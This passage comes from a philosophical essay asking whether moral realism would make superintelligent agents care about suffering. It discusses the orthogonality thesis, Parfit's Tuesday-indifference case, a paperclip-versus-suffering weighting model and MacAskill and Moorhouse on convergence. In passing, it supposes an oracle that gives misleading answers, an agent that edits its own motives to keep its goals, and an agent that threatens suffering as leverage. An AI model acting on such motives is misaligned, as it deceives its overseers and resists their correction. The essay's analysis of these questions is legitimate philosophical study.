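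His best argument about more powerful minds involves an "oracle", a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. Someone could connect it to a machine of human-level ability whose goal is to make paperclips. The machine would use the oracle to predict the result of each option, then choose the one that produced the most paperclips. Together they would be a superintelligent paperclip maximiser. Anyone who thinks this is impossible has to say that nobody could build the oracle, even though every superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its own actions.

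A realist could reply that a sufficiently intelligent oracle would come to care about suffering and start giving misleading answers. But this assumes that intelligence leads to concern for suffering, which is what the realist has to show. Armstrong also points out that a designer who wanted paperclips, and who suspected that intelligent machines drift towards morality, would use every available trick to prevent the drift.

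These arguments make it hard to deny that an intelligent agent could be indifferent to suffering, but they are weaker evidence about how common such agents would be. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises Armstrong's paper for ambiguity on this point, and suggests that researchers might discover a property of intelligence that predicts motivation. Abolitionists could therefore accept that a paperclip maximiser is possible and still hope that most highly intelligent minds will want to end suffering.

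### Would a cleverer mind find out?

The online post *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* argues that superintelligent agents are likely to be moral. More intelligent agents tend to have more true beliefs. If realism is correct, moral facts are part of reality, so these agents should tend to have more true moral beliefs too. Believing that something is wrong gives an agent a reason and a motive not to do it. The post accepts that a brilliant paperclip maker may be possible, but rejects Armstrong's claim that high intelligence constrains goals very little.

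A mind that has mastered mathematics has learned truths it can't see or touch, so it might learn moral truths as well. But mathematical errors tend to produce contradictions, and moral errors may not. In *Knowing What Matters*, Richard Yetter Chappell (2012), a realist, holds that a mistaken morality can be perfectly coherent. He imagines aliens who consider suffering intrinsically good. He thinks they are wrong, but that reasoning from their own starting points needn't show them this. More intelligence might only help them develop their mistaken view in greater detail. On his view, thinkers come to know moral truths if they start with the right sort of psychology, perhaps one that already provisionally takes pain to be bad.

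Pearce and Rawlette can reply to Chappell that experience would correct the aliens, for example if they touched a hot stove and felt the pain. This is a good reply if the disclosure claim is true. But the aliens would then learn from the pain rather than through their intelligence, so a much more intelligent mind that never had such an experience would not be corrected in this way.

The step from moral belief to motivation is weaker. The post acknowledges that it fails if people can sincerely believe that something is wrong without being moved at all, a view philosophers call externalism. Even on one of the views the post offers in support, a moral belief provides only *some* motivation, which other motives could outweigh. One commenter objects that an agent might believe that one moral system is objectively privileged and still see no requirement to conform to it. Another thinks that realism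 might make moral machines slightly more likely, but that a machine able to disempower humanity could still be far short of the intelligence at which this effect mattered.

### The man who ignores Tuesdays

Parfit imagines a man who doesn't care about agony on future Tuesdays. He might choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one next Wednesday. He is a good test of whether knowledge makes an agent care about suffering, because he is already clever and well informed.

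He doesn't seem to be ignorant, since he knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one it hurts, and that the names of the days are only a convention. According to Richard Yetter Chappell's *Parfit's Ethics*, he even knows that he will regret his choice. He has suffered on many Tuesdays, and he grasps the prospect of pain on Wednesday well enough to want to avoid it. Since pain feels the same on both days, it is hard to see what he could know about Wednesday's pain that he doesn't know about Tuesday's. A defender of the motivation claim would therefore struggle to argue that on Monday he doesn't fully grasp how bad Tuesday's agony will be. If he is possible, a mind can know how bad an experience will feel and have no wish to prevent it. The defender has to say that he is impossible, or that people fully grasp a pain only while they are having it. The second answer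 would make the motivation claim nearly useless for predicting how anyone will treat future pain.

Parfit thought that the man was irrational. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he holds that a desire can be open to rational criticism even if it rests on no false belief. He considers the reply that nobody who knew the facts and was thinking clearly would have such a desire. The reply is trivially true if "thinking clearly" partly means having sensible desires. If it is instead a prediction about clear thinkers, Parfit finds it hard to say whether it is true. He adds that a complete theory of rationality should identify irrational desires rather than rely on the hope that nobody has them.

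The man is inconsistent because he treats similar pains differently depending on the day. But Chappell observes that he could remove this inconsistency by becoming indifferent to *all* future agony, which would make things worse. So if he is making a mistake, inconsistency is only part of it. The philosopher David Sobel has suggested how someone who bases all reasons on desires could criticise him. On Tuesday he will want the agony to stop, and that future desire could give him a reason on Monday to prevent it. Chappell replies that the man's desire to escape agony would then matter no more than an equally strong desire to count blades of grass. Many people will share Chappell's conviction that agony matters more, but an antirealist can have this preference without thinking that it corresponds to a fact.

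Street argued in 2009 that the man is less obviously irrational when imagined in detail. If his preferences change at midnight, he is almost like two people at war, one of whom schedules agony for the other. If they don't change, he may be like a monk who walks calmly over hot coals. Street describes a man called Indy who feels detached from his pain every Tuesday and so doesn't mind the prospect of it.

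*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) replies that Indy's pain on Tuesdays may not be as bad as his pain on other days. Even in a dungeon with no calendar, he could tell that it was Tuesday because he had stopped minding the pain. A fairer test would be to offer him a choice between two sessions in an experience machine. The Tuesday session would cause intense suffering and make him believe that it was Wednesday, so that he couldn't detach himself, while the Wednesday session would cause only moderate suffering. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he isn't really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, and if he chooses Tuesday, his attitude seems as crazy as ever.

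This is a good answer to Street's version of the case, and it makes the verdict "only strange" harder to accept. But Bostrom needs only the claim that the man isn't necessarily *unintelligent*. The man might be brilliant at predicting, planning and bargaining, and use these skills to get the surgeon's last appointment on Tuesday.

### One more paperclip

The same problem arises for an agent that weighs suffering against something else. Suppose it has to choose between two outcomes that differ only in how many paperclips and how much suffering they contain:

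- Outcome A contains 100 paperclips and 10 units of suffering.
- Outcome B contains 99 paperclips and no suffering.

The agent scores each outcome as the number of paperclips minus *w* times the amount of suffering, where *w* is the weight it gives a unit of suffering relative to a paperclip. A scores 100 − 10*w* and B scores 99, so the agent prefers B only if *w* is greater than 0.1. If *w* is 0.2, A scores 98 and the agent chooses B, giving up a paperclip to avoid the suffering. If *w* is 0.05, A scores 99.5 and the agent chooses A, accepting the suffering for one more paperclip.

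If the value claim is true and paperclips have no value in themselves, B is better than A. But that doesn't determine *w*, which describes the agent's motives. The agent with *w* at 0.05 cares about suffering but cares more about the extra paperclip. This is the problem CCC raised for Pearce. Even a large *w* might not be enough to prevent the suffering if more paperclips were at stake. If causing the same 10 units of suffering would produce a million extra paperclips, the agent would refuse only if *w* were greater than 100,000.

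A realist will say that an agent with *w* at zero is making a mistake, and has to say that the mistake is a substantive one, namely having no concern for suffering when suffering merits it. The agent needn't have a false belief, because it could agree that B is better and still choose A. Its scores are consistent, since they put all outcomes in a single order. Unlike the man who ignores Tuesdays, it doesn't draw an arbitrary line, because it gives no weight to anyone's suffering on any day.

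An agent who valued something else could be mistaken, but the mistake might make no difference to what the agent does. In *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), the philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane makes a related point about normative realism in general. He agrees that realism is easy to establish, and thinks the underlying problem is about what to do rather than what is true.

The realist should also distinguish agents that know about suffering from those that don't. Parfit (2001) says in *Rationality and Reasons* that people's reasons depend on the facts, while the rationality of what they do depends on their beliefs. If a man falsely believes that his hotel is on fire, it may be rational for him to jump into the canal, although he has no reason to. Similarly, an agent that didn't know its factory hurt anyone could have a reason to close it without being irrational for keeping it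 open.

### Four agents

How much the truth of realism would influence an agent's choices also depends on what the agent can feel. The first case is a machine that **feels nothing and knows of suffering only by report**, for example from reading everything people have written about burns. The machine never has the experience that, on the disclosure claim, reveals the badness, so it would have to learn that suffering is bad from testimony or argument. The impartiality claim would also have to be true, since all the suffering is other people's, and the machine would have to be moved by a belief about a badness it had never felt. If full grasp requires having suffered, the motivation claim doesn't apply to this machine.

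The machine might find it easier to learn about the badness of suffering if the felt-quality claim were false. If a burn is bad because the cook dislikes it, the machine can learn a great deal about its badness from what she says and does. But if the burn is bad because of how it feels, the machine lacks the most important evidence. It could try to give itself the capacity to suffer to find out, but a machine that valued only paperclips would see little point in this.

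An agent that **has feelings but no unpleasant ones** would resemble the blissful posthumans Pearce hopes for. Disclosure could teach it that its pleasures are good. But on Rawlette's view, badness is a different felt quality from goodness, so knowing one wouldn't mean knowing the other. The agent might understand that the cook is missing out on pleasure, but so is a dreamless sleeper, and the cook is much worse off. To learn why, the agent would need testimony or argument, just as the unfeeling machine would. The impartiality claim would also have to be true, and the motivation claim would have to hold for badness understood only indirectly. Otherwise the agent might relieve suffering only when this was an efficient way to produce more pleasure.

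An agent that **suffers but cares only about its own suffering** already has the relevant experience of suffering. The felt-quality, value and disclosure claims could all be true of its own pain, and it would still ignore the cook's pain. Realism would influence how it treats her only if the impartiality claim were also true and the motivation claim extended to pains the agent doesn't feel.

Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and Time*, asks why an egoist should count her own future pains but nobody else's. He imagines a man called Proximus, who puts off pain even when he knows that this will make it much worse. The egoist can't object that a pain hurts just as much when it comes later, because it also hurts just as much when someone else feels it.

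Another of Parfit's cases suggests how the agent might resist. A patient wakes in hospital and can't remember whether he had ten hours of agonising surgery yesterday or is about to have one hour of it today. Most people in his position would hope they had already had the ten hours, and most wouldn't consider this irrational. They care less about yesterday's pain even though they don't think it was any less painful. If people can reasonably care less about their own past pain, the agent can ask why it may not care less about the cook's pain. A realist could answer that nobody can do anything about the past, but Parfit points out that people also dread future pain they can't prevent.

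An agent that **suffers and can edit its own motives** is the hardest to predict. Even if all five claims are true, it might escape their influence. Bostrom argues that agents usually have a reason to protect their final goals, because they are more likely to achieve a goal if they continue to have it. Suppose the agent has *w* at zero and predicts that feeling agony would raise it to 1. It would then score A at only 90 and choose B, so there would be 99 paperclips instead of 100. That is a loss by its present standards, so it has a reason to avoid the agony. If it had already suffered and *w* was at 1, it would have a similar reason not to reset *w* to zero, because its later self would then choose A.

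So it matters a great deal whether the agent suffers before or after it gains the power to edit its goals. Realism would constrain this agent only if a stronger form of the motivation claim were true, on which the agent couldn't avoid grasping how bad suffering is, or couldn't remove its concern afterwards. Agony might even prompt a hasty edit, since the agent could stop minding pain by deleting the part of itself that minds. However, Bostrom allows that some agents have final goals about their own goals, such as becoming compassionate. An agent that wanted to value whatever is really worth valuing would have a reason to seek out the experience of suffering.

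### Would reflection bring them together?

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse doubt that many people have that last sort of goal. In *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), they think that even under fairly good conditions, people with access to superintelligent advice are unlikely to come to share an accurate view of what is good and be motivated to promote it.

Their argument covers both realism and antirealism. If realism is true, they expect the correct moral view to strike most people as weird or even alien. If moral beliefs motivate by their nature, people may avoid learning truths that would make them act against their own interests. If moral beliefs don't, people may learn the truth and ignore it. If antirealism is true, there is little reason to expect people who start from different values and reflect in different ways to end up with the same values. The essay compares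 present agreement to people who have each walked ten metres from the same spot and are still close together, but may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

Superintelligent advisers might not do much to change this, because people could choose advisers who already share their outlook, as politicians do. Wealth would not necessarily make people generous either. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires give away about 6 per cent of what their fortunes would earn at a 5 per cent return.

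Some of these doubts apply less to suffering than to the good future as a whole. The essay points out that even two classical utilitarians might disagree about which experiences are best, and about which brains or other physical structures produce them most efficiently. People can agree to end agony without agreeing on the best kind of bliss, so an abolitionist can reasonably expect more convergence on ending suffering than on what should replace it. But the doubts about motivation apply fully to suffering, since most people already believe strangers' agony is bad and do little about it.

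MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in trade between people with different values. Trade could help even with an agent that gives suffering no weight. That agent gets one fewer paperclip if it chooses B, so someone who cares about suffering could offer it two paperclips to do so. It would then have 101 instead of 100, and nobody would have to suffer. This could work even if the agent learned nothing about value and all five claims were false. But an agent that doesn't care about suffering might also threaten to cause it unless others give it what it wants, and the essay treats threats as a serious problem for this kind of bargain.
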